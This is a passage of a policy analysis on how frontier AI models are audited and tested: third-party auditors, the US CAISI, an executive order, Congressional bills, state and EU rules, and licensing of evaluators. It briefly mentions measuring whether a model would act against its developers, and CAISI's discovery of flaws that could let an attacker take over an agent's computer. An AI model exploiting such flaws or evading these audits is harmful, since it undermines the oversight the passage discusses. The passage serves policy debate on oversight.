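Cotra's objection is the most damaging. She thinks companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that the science of measuring loss of control is too young for standards. Even with complete access to a company, an auditor could have no agreed way of telling whether a model would act against its developers. She wants third parties to investigate and publish evidence first. Her objection is strong against expecting an AAL-2 audit to settle whether a model is safe. It is weaker against audits of plainer claims, such as whether the company monitors all of its agents or paused training when it said it did.

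A company could also advertise its audit level as though it were a safety grade. An audit that finds a model dangerous could still be AAL-2. Customers already misread management certificates this way, so auditors would have to print the finding next to the level.

The paper proposing the scheme lists contributors from METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test products or models and could gain work from an audit requirement. However, these contributors also know the work best. According to the paper, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim, except in Brundage's case.

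### The government as evaluator

The federal government can test models itself through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

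Government testers have nothing to sell, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that no private laboratory should have. Their main limit is staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for regulating frontier AI, warns that a rule requiring CAISI's assessment would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every release. It also notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so relying on government assessment might be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from scratch.

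In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

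That description seems fair. A developer may refuse to take part, but it now knows that the government can pull a model from the market. This arrangement puts similar pressure on developers to an ordinary licence but gives them less protection. A licence comes with published conditions, which an applicant can read and, if refused, argue about in court.

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House finished its framework in August and decided not to publish it. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November. There is a good case for keeping some of it secret, because developers could train their models to pass published tests, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help people who intend harm.

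None of that justifies hiding the rules on who must submit a model, how long the government has, and what happens if the model fails. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies alike. Equal treatment is a current concern because the government has also been fighting Anthropic in court over the military's use of its models. The public can't check whether officials had good reasons for the June withdrawal, though they may have had excellent ones.

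### The proposals before Congress

Members of Congress have made several proposals to give testing a legal basis, but none was law as of 4 December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares Trahan's revised version with two newer proposals. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) covers the text that Anthropic had circulated privately.

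| Proposal | Who evaluates | What can follow a bad result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | A new regulator in the Commerce Department could block the model | Introduced in July, since revised |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Evaluators under a new Commerce regulator | The developer would not get the approval it needs for release | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The government could block the model or limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
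| VET AI Act (Hickenlooper and Capito) | Internal or outside evaluators, following voluntary NIST guidelines | Nothing automatic | First introduced in 2024 |
| Anthropic's bill | Outside evaluators, with no licence | The government could block the model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked in October; Anthropic is rewriting part of it |

The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators the most access, because they would work inside the companies. They would also answer to the government, so developers could not choose a friendly auditor. The draft would make developers liable when their models harm third parties by acting in unintended ways, so a company would remain responsible after passing an evaluation. Most of these provisions would take 18 months to start, and developers could release and replace several generations of models in that time.

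The VET AI Act is the mildest proposal and the most relevant to the benefits agency. NIST would write guidelines for evaluating many kinds of AI systems, and an advisory committee would recommend qualifications for evaluators. Compliance would be voluntary for developers, but agencies could copy the guidelines into contracts instead of each writing their own.

Safety advocates disliked the high bar that Anthropic's bill set for blocking a model. If the government can act only when it can prove in court that catastrophe is imminent, it cannot use serious but uncertain evidence from an auditor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Anthropic said the bill's wording on state law was not precise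 enough.

The same dispute arose over the Great American AI Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act came. That draft included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought the ban would make it do more harm than good as written. The three main proposals now leave stronger state laws in place.

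All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The sponsors could then usefully spend more time on who chooses and pays the auditor. Public debate has mostly been about the power to block a model, but a regulator with that power still depends on what auditors report. Gujarat's regulator, for example, had the power to close factories but relied on false readings from auditors the factories had hired.

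### State and European rules

State lawmakers have mostly asked for disclosure, in line with what CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach and does not require outside audits. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce,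 but a developer that doesn't want an evaluator may make little effort to find one.

### Whether to license evaluators

Supporters of licensing want the government to decide who may carry out a required audit. The main attraction is that a regulator can revoke the licence of a lax auditor. This gives auditors a reason to be strict even if it loses them a client, because they will survive losing one client but may not survive losing their licence. Licensing also makes it harder for developers to shop around for an inexperienced firm, and gives them some assurance that whoever sees their secrets has passed a security check.

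One argument against licensing evaluators is that capable ones are scarce, and a slow or expensive licence would make the shortage worse. Officials could also refuse a licence to an evaluator who had embarrassed the government or a favoured company. And if Cotra is right about the state of the science, examiners would not know what to test applicants on. A licence based on this year's tests might keep out the researchers who invent better ones.

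These objections apply mostly to licences that certify skill. A regulator doesn't need a mature science to ban auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, require them to disclose talks about jobs with those companies, check security, or stop developers from vetoing reports. It could impose those conditions now on anyone who does a required audit, and publish each auditor's record for a later licensing board to use. METR would have to answer questions about its ties to Anthropic, and Accenture about its sales of Claude. Both might pass with safeguards, but the developer would no longer make that decision.
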